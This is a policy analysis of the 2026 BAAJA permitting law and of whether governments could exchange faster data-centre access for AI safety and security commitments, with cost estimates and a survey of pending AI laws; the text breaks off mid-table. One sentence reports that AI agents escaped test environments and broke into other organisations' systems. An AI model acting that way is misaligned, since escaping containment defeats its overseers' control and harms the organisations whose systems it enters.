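Two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, introduced BAAJA on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The House accepted the Senate's text without changes.

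The four senators' substitute text, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), confirms that NEPA doesn't require any particular outcome. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists more practical changes in the bill as introduced. An agency could combine two or more categorical exclusions, so a project that fitted no single exclusion might still avoid a longer study. The agency could also skip its own study if a state, a tribe or another federal process had already produced an equivalent one. Other agencies would have to accept the lead agency's decision about how much study a project needed.

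Federal agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. The new rules on lawsuits mostly took effect at once. Joule Post describes the main changes:

| | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| What a court can do about a flawed review | Cancel the approval or halt construction | Send the review back for correction while the project goes ahead |
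| Who can sue | Anyone claiming injury from the decision | People who raised the issue during public comment and allege direct harm |

A court can also no longer grant a preliminary injunction, which stops work while a case is pending, based only on a possible NEPA violation. The bill sends more cases straight to the appeals courts, which could remove a stage of litigation. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* warn that this won't necessarily speed up results.

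Joule Post cites two studies of how long lawsuits delay projects. Resources for the Future, a research institute, looked at solar and wind projects that had been through a full environmental impact statement. Those challenged in court took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the rest. Lawsuits may not explain all of the 15-month gap, since a wind farm in a sensitive habitat is probably both slower to build and more likely to be challenged. The Breakthrough Institute, which generally favours faster construction, examined 387 appeals court cases decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

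These figures cover energy projects. A data centre on private land often needs no full federal review, so its developer would gain mostly from faster approval of the power lines, pipelines and power plants that serve it. The law also does more for water permits than for AI. For instance, it doubles the life of nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act to ten years and makes it harder for states to refuse water quality certification.

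The law's critics mainly worry about the environment and the abuse of power. Sambhav Sankar of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) that NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies in court. A company could finish building before the agency corrected its review, so the correction would come too late to protect the site. Dillen, also writing for Earthjustice, warns in *What Will BAAJA Do?* (2026) that the law gives the President more legal room to make corrupt deals and approve harmful projects. According to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026), other opponents told reporters that faster permits weren't worth the loss of environmental and tribal protections, although several clean energy groups supported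 the law.

### What BAAJA asks of data centres and promises permit holders

The serious condition that BAAJA imposes on data centres is financial. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) explains how it works. Before a utility builds or upgrades equipment for a covered data centre, it must get a financial guarantee or other funding from the operator. The operator then pays all the transmission costs assigned to it, and may still owe them if it later ends its contract or stops buying electricity. Utilities can't charge households and other customers extra for electricity costs tied to the data centre.

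Much of the detail is unsettled. FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules on sharing the costs. Congress has also given it more power over the grid, including the ability to sometimes override state decisions, according to Camacho and Tamborrino (2026), in *Congress notched the permitting reform win*. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that data centres could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than under existing policy (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*). FERC's rules could raise or lower that figure substantially.

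This is a mandate, so an operator covered by the rules must pay whether or not it benefits from faster permits, and it can't avoid the duty by turning down federal help. It also shows that Congress was willing to put binding duties on data centres in the same law that sped up construction. Congress was under strong public pressure to do so over electricity bills. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. It concludes that the bill would help the industry in some ways but would not be entirely good for it.

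The law also protects companies from the government. Until now an agency could block a project without refusing it. IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* explains that a review starts only after the agency has accepted an application and declared it complete, so officials can stall by asking for more documents. Approval didn't always protect a project either. In December 2025 the administration suspended leases for existing offshore wind projects, which IFP describes as cancelling them retroactively.

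IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) says BAAJA addresses this with firm deadlines and limits on agencies' authority over permits, backed by strong remedies. ABC News reports that the law makes it harder for the federal government to withdraw approval from a project with a final permit. The Senate text has separate sections on maintaining existing permits, treating particular types of project fairly and avoiding unreasonable delays.

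Wind and solar companies had the most obvious reason to want this protection. Josh Harder, a California Democrat, warned that the administration would pay "a very high price" if it continued its "political vendetta" against them (DiGangi, 2026, *Permitting bill heads to Trump’s desk as Democrats eye additional reforms*). Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms* argues for protecting every kind of federal permit. Under its proposal, the government would have to compensate a company that followed the terms of its approval but lost it because policy changed. Data centres would benefit from the same certainty, but punishing an operator that broke an AI commitment could become harder.

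### Less to offer in return for commitments

No section heading in the Senate text mentions AI safety, model testing or the protection of model weights. The headings that clearly concern data centres cover ratepayer protection, data collection on "computational load entities" (large computing facilities) and a community assistance programme. News accounts of the data centre rules also describe duties related to costs and grid planning. A clause on grid data might cover cybersecurity, but nothing in these accounts suggests that companies must accept an AI commitment to get a faster permit.

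A government can't get safety commitments from a company in exchange for something the company already has by law. Before December 2026, Congress could have offered protection from late lawsuits only to developers that agreed to guard their model weights or test their models. Now developers that refuse to do either also get the 150-day limit on filing lawsuits.

Suppose a project normally takes 60 months, and the government offers to get it done in 36 if the developer accepts strict security. The offer saves 24 months. If a new law cuts the normal time to 48 months for everyone, the same offer saves only 12, and a developer that would lose 15 months to the security measures no longer has a reason to accept. People who put construction first would see this as a good result, because every project's normal time is a year shorter.

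IFP has supported both approaches. The year after it proposed the zones, it called BAAJA potentially the most ambitious effort to streamline permitting in modern American history. The two are compatible because the government can still offer developers things that BAAJA doesn't, such as a lease on federal land, a loan or an earlier place in the queue for gas turbines. An agency could attach conditions to any of these if it had the legal authority.

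Congress could also take back some of the general relief and offer it again with conditions. But that would require another law, which would have to either single out AI data centres or take the relief away from wind farms, pipelines and transmission lines too.

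## The case for legal duties or slower building instead of a trade

Many people who want strict rules for AI developers also reject the trade. Some think governments should legally require safety from every frontier developer without giving anything in return. Others object to the data centres themselves and want companies to build them slowly or not at all. A strict law on model testing would satisfy people who want legal duties even if data centres were built twice as fast, but it wouldn't help residents worried about their town's water supply.

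### Requiring safety instead of buying it

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. The coalition complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

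A lease with penalties is firmer than the voluntary promises the coalition had in mind. But its terms bind only developers that sign it, and a company with its own land and gas turbines may not want one. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sees a similar problem with independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he says only legislation will make every company accept them.

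The companies that refuse the trade may be the ones that most need its conditions. Suppose faster power would save each of two developers nine months. One already tests its models thoroughly, so a testing condition would delay it by a month. The other would have to hire a testing team and rework its release schedule, which would delay it by a year. Only the careful developer signs. The government has then saved that developer nine months, mostly in exchange for tests the developer was already running, and has no new way to constrain the other.

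Rewarding companies for meeting a duty can also suggest that the duty is optional. Cities require restaurants to keep rats out of the kitchen and don't offer them faster building permits in return. A developer that expects a reward for testing also has a reason to put off testing until the government makes an offer. Still, a government can later require what it first rewarded. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge was voluntary in March 2026, and much of it was law by December.

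Contract terms can also disappear quietly. President Biden's lease terms lasted about six months before President Trump revoked the order behind them. Even after signing a lease, the two parties can agree to change it. If a new administration wants to drop a testing clause, the developer will probably agree, and perhaps nobody else will have a right to object. A statute is harder to remove because repealing it takes a public vote in both chambers of Congress, although an administration that dislikes a testing law can still leave the testing office short of staff.

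### What existing and proposed laws leave to add

How much a trade could add depends on what the law already requires, and especially on whether a government can stop a dangerous release.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None, but the state can seek fines from a developer that breaks its own safety framework |
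| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | None, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Yes, within the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill announced on 3 December | Yes, every advanced model would need approval |
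| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, and models would have to meet federal standards |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and lets the government check what they say about them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

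California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, but each company writes its own. The state can punish a company for breaking its promises but has little power over one that promises too little. If a trade required only a published framework, the developer would get faster access for doing what California already requires. A lease could add to SB 53 by stating which test results stop a release and who judges them.

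A trade could add more on security. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but sets no minimum standard for that protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or an injury. If a spy quietly copied a model's weights, the developer might not have to report it. A lease could require the developer to report any theft within a day, even if no one had been hurt.

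The EU AI Act already goes further than the state laws. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must test them, reduce serious risks and provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. An American lease could still add a definition of "adequate", such as SL4 by a certain date.

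A lease could also lock in too much detail. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. A thirty-year lease that lists particular tests would have the same problem, so the lease would have to refer instead to standards that someone keeps up to date.

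California may soon require by law some of what a trade would secure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations released in November. The state would write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. These are only recommendations so far, but Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

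The three proposals in Congress share a basic design, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

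If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as drafted, the government would have very few safety commitments left to seek through a trade. It could then offer land and electricity in exchange for better protection of model weights, which is what IFP originally wanted. But none of the three proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Its one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, says it would give companies clear rules and have outsiders check their work, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

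Legislators bargain over safety rules too. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, combined duties for developers with a broad override of state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that the override made it harmful on balance. The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had a narrower override. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws. So even a duty that Congress imposes on everyone may involve a concession, and under these earlier bills the states would have lost some of their power to regulate AI.

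### Whether a trade would be quicker or stricter

Defenders of the trade can reply that a government could sign a lease long before Congress passes a strict law. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praised Congress for going from the Great American AI Act draft to the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

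Even after a bill passes, its measures can take a long time to start. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028. By contrast, Biden's order allowed less than six months to find sites, take bids and choose winners.

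Biden's schedule looks slower once construction is included. The main security term covered models developed at the sites, which were not due to run at full capacity until almost three years after the order. A trade would take effect faster than a statute only if its duties began on signing and covered the developer's models wherever it trained them. A developer would presumably want more in return for accepting those duties.

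Defenders of a trade also reply that it can ask for more than legislators will approve. That argument was more convincing in 2025, the year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had since moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Then, over one summer, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents. In September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

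The three proposals before Congress demand much more on safety than Biden's lease terms did. All of them would let the government block a release, which his evaluation term did not. A future lease could be just as strict, but only if developers accepted it. A law needs votes in Congress rather than the developers' consent, though developers can lobby against it.

The executive branch can also press companies without offering them infrastructure. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. This pressure uses no federal land and can start within weeks, but it is no more durable than a lease, since a later president could drop it.

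A trade therefore looks most useful as a stopgap, particularly for security, where the state laws set no minimum. Having a trade in place would be a poor reason to delay a statute. If developers argued that their leases made new laws unnecessary, the public could end up with weaker rules than it would have had without the trade.

### The case against the buildings

People who oppose faster construction don't necessarily want stricter AI laws. The AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that the AI boom has brought no clear public benefit, and that nobody has worked out how to reliably supply data centres with what they need. It argues that any federal agency would have little justification for turning over public land to private technology companies.

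Someone who uses AI at work every day could disagree with AI Now about the benefit and still accept its argument. A company with a useful product can build on land it buys from a willing seller, so an agency should have to explain why the project needs public land.

If Congress won't ban these projects, AI Now wants it to impose conditions. It would require public ownership and renewable power, and ban oil, gas and nuclear power at the sites, including diesel backup generators. A project that drew on a local aquifer or regional power lines would need state and local approval, and a community could refuse it. The data centres would also pay the equivalent of the state and local taxes that public land is exempt from.

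A frontier developer would get almost nothing from this arrangement. Public research institutions would own and run the data centres, partly to explore AI research that doesn't depend on ever larger models. AI Now is proposing a different use for the land, so its list is little help in judging what a company would accept in exchange for speed.

### Moratoriums and the November votes

Some campaigns go beyond federal land. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. Local campaigns have had more success. In June 2026 Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first place in the country to ban data centres by public vote, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026). Only another ballot measure can lift the ban.

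On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that they went against data centres in 40 of them, approving bans, moratoriums and other limits. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so this isn't a national sample, but the result fits the national poll that Heatmap reported.

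The issue also mattered in larger races. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes the Democratic campaigns in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called on the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centres. One research group projects that the exemption will cost almost $3.3 billion.

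Most of the reported complaints were not about AI models. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. A company can do something about these by paying for grid upgrades, recycling its cooling water or choosing another site. None of these steps would prevent it from training a dangerous model in the building, and even perfect testing of its models would not prevent it from draining an aquifer.

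### Slower building as a brake on AI

Some people want fewer data centres because they are afraid of AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, who called for a national moratorium in December 2025, has warned about lost jobs, the power of technology companies, and the possibility that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. A voter who wants a slowdown could reasonably oppose a data centre even if it used no local water and lowered everyone's electricity bill.

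The argument is that developers need more computing power to train more capable models, so slower construction would give researchers and legislators more time to prepare. How much time is uncertain. Suppose the computing power available to developers would otherwise double every year, and local bans keep it 20% below that path. Developers would then reach any given amount of computing power late by:

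log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32 years

That is about four months, which may be an overestimate, because a company turned away by one town can try another or build abroad. It can also move existing chips from serving customers to training, or find ways to train a model with less computing power. A complete national halt would cause a longer delay, which would grow for as long as the halt lasted, but it wouldn't stop construction in other countries.

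In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress adopted national safeguards. This is close to the trade in reverse, since developers would get no new sites until the safeguards existed. The safeguards would then apply to everyone, so no company could avoid them by turning down a deal, but Congress would first have to stop an entire industry from building data centres. In December Congress passed BAAJA instead.

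### Whether conditions are better than none

The usual reply to people who oppose construction is that companies will build anyway, so the public should at least get some conditions. AI Now's fallback list reflects this reasoning. Even after 40 local defeats, developers have thousands of other places to build. If a developer would have opened the same site on the same date without a deal, any useful condition is a gain.

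But the trade also makes the site open sooner. An opponent might have to choose between a site that opens in 2028 with strong security and one that opens in 2030 with ordinary security. Someone mainly worried about theft might choose 2028, while someone who thinks society needs two more years to prepare for more capable models would reasonably choose 2030.

The reply is strongest for the speed Congress has already given everyone through BAAJA, since refusing a trade won't bring back the old delays. It is weaker for federal land, where the government can decline to sign a lease. The developer might then build on private land with no AI conditions, but it would need approval from the county board and perhaps the voters.

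The conditions also have to address what people object to. A rule about who can copy model weights does little for a resident who voted against a data centre because of electricity bills. Someone who fears what the models will do gains little from IFP's zones, which would speed up training and require only security. The local governments that can now refuse a site have no staff who can judge a model, so they are more likely to ask for lower bills or money for schools than for a safety test.

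## Whether faster access is worth enough for developers to accept

A trade changes nothing unless developers accept it. A developer will compare the deal with the best thing it could do without one, and accept if:

v × (T₀ − T₁) > C

T₀ is the number of months until the site would open without the deal. T₁ is the number with the deal, including any time the conditions add. v is the value of opening one month earlier, and C is the cost of meeting the conditions, beyond what the developer would have spent anyway. T₀ depends on the developer's outside option, the best route open to it if it refuses the deal. If that route costs more, perhaps because the developer would have to build its own power plant, the developer subtracts the extra cost from C.

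### What a month is worth

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and that computing equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of such sites. The brokerage Bernstein puts the total at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Suppose a developer has a finished site worth $40 billion and no electricity to run it. If its money costs 10% a year, the idle site costs:

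$40 billion × 0.10 ÷ 12 ≈ $333 million a month

If strong security would cost $2 billion, the deal has to save:

$2 billion ÷ $333 million ≈ 6 months

The six months is a net figure, so if vetting staff and checking hardware would add three months, the government has to take nine months off the rest of the schedule. A developer that thinks the government has only a two-in-three chance of delivering would want a promise of thirteen or fourteen months.

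The $2 billion is an assumption, equal to 5% of the cost of the site, and stopping the best state hackers could cost much more or less. The time the deal has to save also depends on the cost of capital. At 6% a year, the idle site costs $200 million a month, so the deal has to save ten months to cover the $2 billion.

The sum also assumes that the chips are already in the building. If the supplier hasn't delivered them, they aren't idle, and the developer may not have paid for most of them. Without the computing equipment, only about $13 billion of buildings and power equipment is unused.

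On the other hand, the sum leaves out the falling value of chips that have already arrived. If computing equipment has a working life of four years, as IFP assumes, $27 billion of it loses about $556 million in value a month, even if nobody switches it on.

The largest omission is lost revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says a gigawatt brings in $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that that figure matches the price of contracts lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or more pay a quarter to just under half as much.

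| What the developer counts | Cost of a month's delay | Net saving needed to cover $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital, chips not delivered | $111 million | 18 months |
| Cost of capital, whole site idle | $333 million | 6 months |
| Cost of capital and ageing equipment | $889 million | A little over 2 months |
| Revenue at long-contract prices | $0.8–1.7 billion | 5 to 10 weeks |
| Revenue at short-contract prices | $3.3 billion | Under 3 weeks |

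Adding these rows together would double-count the loss, because revenue pays for the capital and the ageing equipment. Revenue also overstates the loss a little, since an idle site buys almost no electricity. But a developer racing to release a model first might value a month of earlier access at more than any price in the table.

Idle capital is a good measure of the loss from a short, unexpected delay, but it understates the loss from a long delay that is known in advance. A company that knows a site can't get power until 2031 won't buy chips for it in 2027 and leave them idle for four years. It will lose little capital, but it will lose four years of revenue and whatever models it would have trained there.

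The trade is more attractive for larger sites. A 5-gigawatt site costs about $200 billion, so each idle month costs $1.7 billion. Much of the security work, such as vetting researchers or rewriting the software that handles model weights, wouldn't cost five times as much as it would at a 1-gigawatt site. This supports IFP's decision to limit its zones to sites of at least 5 gigawatts.

The company that benefits most from faster access may not be the one that has to carry out the security measures. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shift towards leases and joint ventures, in which outside investors own the data centre and the developer rents it. The owner then bears much of the cost of an idle building, while the developer has to change how its staff work to meet the security commitments. The developer may refuse a deal that is good for the two companies together unless the owner shares the gain,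 for instance through lower rent.

Safety commitments are harder to price than the security commitments discussed so far, because a failed test could stop a product. If a developer expects a model to earn $2 billion a month and sees a one-in-five chance that a testing requirement will delay it by three months, the expected cost is $1.2 billion. The developer takes this risk with every release but benefits from opening the site early only once. With two such models a year for four years, the expected cost comes to $9.6 billion, which equals the cost of 29 months of idle capital at the 1-gigawatt site.

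### How much time each lever could save

According to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a data centre, its power plants and its transmission lines may each need land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities. The developer generally has to wait for all of these permits before it can start building, and a frontier data centre then takes 18 to 24 months to build. Connecting a power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, but construction can go ahead in the meantime.

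Because some of these waits overlap, shortening one of them may not help. Suppose permits take 24 months and construction then takes another 24, while the grid connection, which starts at the same time as permitting, takes 60. If the government halves the permitting time, the site still reaches full power in month 60, so an agency that controls only the permits can't offer this developer an earlier date. Halving the connection time instead saves 12 months, because permits and construction still take 48. Halving both saves 24 months.

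Federal permits now offer little leverage over data centres on private land, which mostly need state and local approvals. BAAJA has already given every developer faster reviews of power lines and pipelines. An agency could still promise to finish reviews before the law's deadlines, but that would probably save months rather than years.

Local consent has become a bigger obstacle. Heatmap News says fights over data centres have broken out in hundreds of towns in a year, and the law firm Holland & Hart, in *permitting the ai buildout*, describes water and local land use as rising risks for projects. The federal government can't overrule a county's zoning decision just because a developer has agreed to protect its model weights.

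The federal government can, however, offer developers federal land. Anthropic asked for leases on Defense and Energy Department sites so that developers could avoid state and local zoning and go through a NEPA review instead. It argued that the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power to speed up a county's.

BAAJA has probably made this exchange more attractive, because federal land has become quicker to use and private land harder to build on. The developer would still need some state approvals, such as an air permit, and state consent for any transmission line that leaves federal land.

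OpenAI has joined a project of this kind in Pike County, Ohio, on private land and land the Energy Department controls at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly through existing grid infrastructure. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* gives the full size as about 8 gigawatts, so the existing connections help most with the first tenth.

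A faster grid connection could save the most time, but utilities and regional operators control it. Anthropic wanted utilities to cut connection times to two or three years, from four to six, and suggested federal orders only as a last resort. One option was an emergency power that the Energy Secretary would have to renew every 90 days, which is a weak basis for a $40 billion investment.

Equipment is a separate problem, because a priority order could get one developer its transformers sooner only by making another buyer wait longer. Anthropic proposed a national reserve of transformers, breakers and turbines, which the government would build by guaranteeing to buy them when prices fell below a set level. Officials could then offer a developer a transformer from the reserve instead of a better place in the queue. But prices are unlikely to fall that far while manufacturers have years of orders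 to fill, so the reserve would do little for sites opening soon.

The federal government can save a domestic developer almost no time in getting chips, and opening a building in month 30 is of little use if the chips arrive in month 40.

Timing limits every lever. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a site would need its main approvals by 2026 to operate by 2028. A deal signed in 2027 would therefore mostly affect sites opening in 2029 or later. A developer deciding whether to sign would have to guess how much it will need those sites.

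### What a developer can do if it refuses

Most developers can refuse a federal deal and build on private land. If the private site already has local approval and a date for its grid connection, the deal may save no time. The developer would then reject any condition that cost it money.

A developer facing a long wait for the grid can generate power on site. IFP describes developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a data centre, learned that the utility would need an extensive study, and decided to build their own power source. The Congressional Research Service lists much larger plans, including 360 megawatts of gas turbines at Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 gigawatts at Homer City, Pennsylvania. According to sources the service cites, some developers said that supplying their own power was faster because it avoided some of the regulation that applies to utilities.

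Developers can afford to pay a lot for faster access. At IFP's price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site running constantly uses about $66 million of electricity a month. Paying double would add $66 million a month, a fifth of the cost of leaving the site idle.

On-site power can make a deal much less valuable. Suppose the grid would reach a site in month 60, or in month 36 with a federal deal. The deal saves 24 months if the developer would otherwise wait for the grid, but only six if on-site gas could open the site in month 42. In the second case, the deal would also spare the developer 18 months of gas power, saving about $1.2 billion if gas power costs twice as much as grid power. Together, the earlier opening and the savings could still outweigh the $2 billion cost of security.

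Gas plants need turbines, which are scarce, and the plants usually require separate state approvals. Anthropic doubted that a developer could put 5 gigawatts of generation beside a single data centre by 2028, noting that America's largest nuclear plants produce only about 4 to 4.5. It also valued the grid for its reliability and as a place to sell spare power. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* describes a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, that would let companies build isolated power systems quickly if they paid the full cost. They would have to give up any connection to the grid, which may not be realistic for every data centre.

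So developers of medium-sized sites would probably lose the least by refusing, while those planning the very largest training sites, where IFP most wants strong security, would probably lose the most.

A developer could also go abroad, most likely to the Gulf. IFP expected the United Arab Emirates to triple its data centre power use between 2022 and 2026. But much of the best engineering talent is in the United States, and export licences for chips give the US government some control over moves abroad. If it attached similar security conditions to those licences, a developer would gain little by leaving to avoid them.

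A developer's decision also depends on which laws it expects. If it expects Congress to require the same protection in two years, signing now only means complying two years early. A developer that expects no such law will weigh the full burden of the commitment.

### What developers have asked for and offered

Anthropic's requests suggest that it cares most about speed. Besides leases, it asked for faster grid connections, federal help with transmission lines, and an advance review of the environmental effects of data centres in general. It justified these requests largely by citing national security and competition with China. It did not offer to accept binding safety or security duties in return, and the cybersecurity rules it proposed were for imported energy equipment.

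This doesn't show that Anthropic would have refused such duties. A company asking for something for free has no reason to offer commitments in return. Requests are also weak evidence of how much a company values each item, because adding one more to a policy paper takes little effort.

Developers' own offers are better evidence of what they would accept. OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones", where governments would speed up permits, and said that states providing support could require companies to share some of the new computing capacity. OpenAI (2025) asked for the zones again in its reply to the Energy Department. The company was willing to discuss giving something in return for public help, but it proposed sharing computing capacity, not making a safety or security commitment.

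OpenAI made a much fuller offer on 5 November 2026, two days after voters rejected data centres in dozens of local ballots. Its *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* presents a National Community Compact of the company's own promises and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint for legislators. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) sets out the terms. At future campuses that it owns and operates, OpenAI would pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure. Before major spending began, it would provide financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancelled or shrank a project. Each campus would have its own agreement with residents, a water plan, published noise studies and annual progress reports.

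In the blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress for faster transmission upgrades and larger tax incentives for clean electricity. It also wanted easier grid connections for campuses that can safely cut their consumption when power is short. OpenAI already has an agreement allowing Georgia Power to reduce deliveries to a planned campus by up to 1,000 megawatts, and it offered in *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* to develop similar arrangements elsewhere.

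None of the terms EconoTimes describes concerns testing models or protecting model weights. OpenAI made its promises mainly to the local residents, utilities and state regulators who can delay its buildings. If a utility will connect a campus sooner because the campus can cut its demand, the developer has less need to make security commitments to the federal government in exchange for faster access.

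The sums in these offers are small compared with the cost of delay. OpenAI promised a $40 million community fund for the Ohio project. At a 10% annual cost of capital, leaving a finished 8-gigawatt campus idle would cost that much in about 11 hours. The fund shows that OpenAI values local goodwill at $40 million or more, but the company might have paid far more if residents could have insisted on it.

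In its blueprint, OpenAI proposed that governments publish the terms of tax incentives, attach measurable commitments to them and recover the benefits when developers fall short. This is encouraging for supporters of the trade, because a company that accepts such terms for commitments on jobs would find it awkward to argue that they are unworkable for commitments on security.

### Paying for what companies already do

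Additionality is the extent to which a condition makes a developer do more than it would have done anyway or already had to do by law. OpenAI's promise to pay for its electricity shows how little a condition can add. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that the company first made this promise in January. Anthropic made a similar one in February, and Google did the same for a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming on the day OpenAI announced its new pledges. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, OpenAI says it was preparing the new pledges before the November vote.

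If a government had given OpenAI a faster grid connection in November in return for a promise that OpenAI would pay its own power costs, the government would have received a promise that OpenAI had already made ten months earlier and that BAAJA would largely turn into law within a month.

The same could easily happen with AI commitments. Several large cloud companies already run services certified to FedRAMP High, one of the standards on IFP's list, so they could extend those controls to a new site more cheaply than a start-up could introduce them. Leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities before release, so a condition that only required testing would change little. Requiring them to hold back a model that failed might change a great deal.

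Companies that already meet a standard tend to join first, because their cost of complying, C, is close to zero. Suppose three developers each value a month of earlier access at $333 million, and reaching the required level of security would cost them $100 million, $1.5 billion and $4 billion.

| Net months saved | Value to each developer | Who joins | New security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 billion | The one facing $100 million | $100 million |
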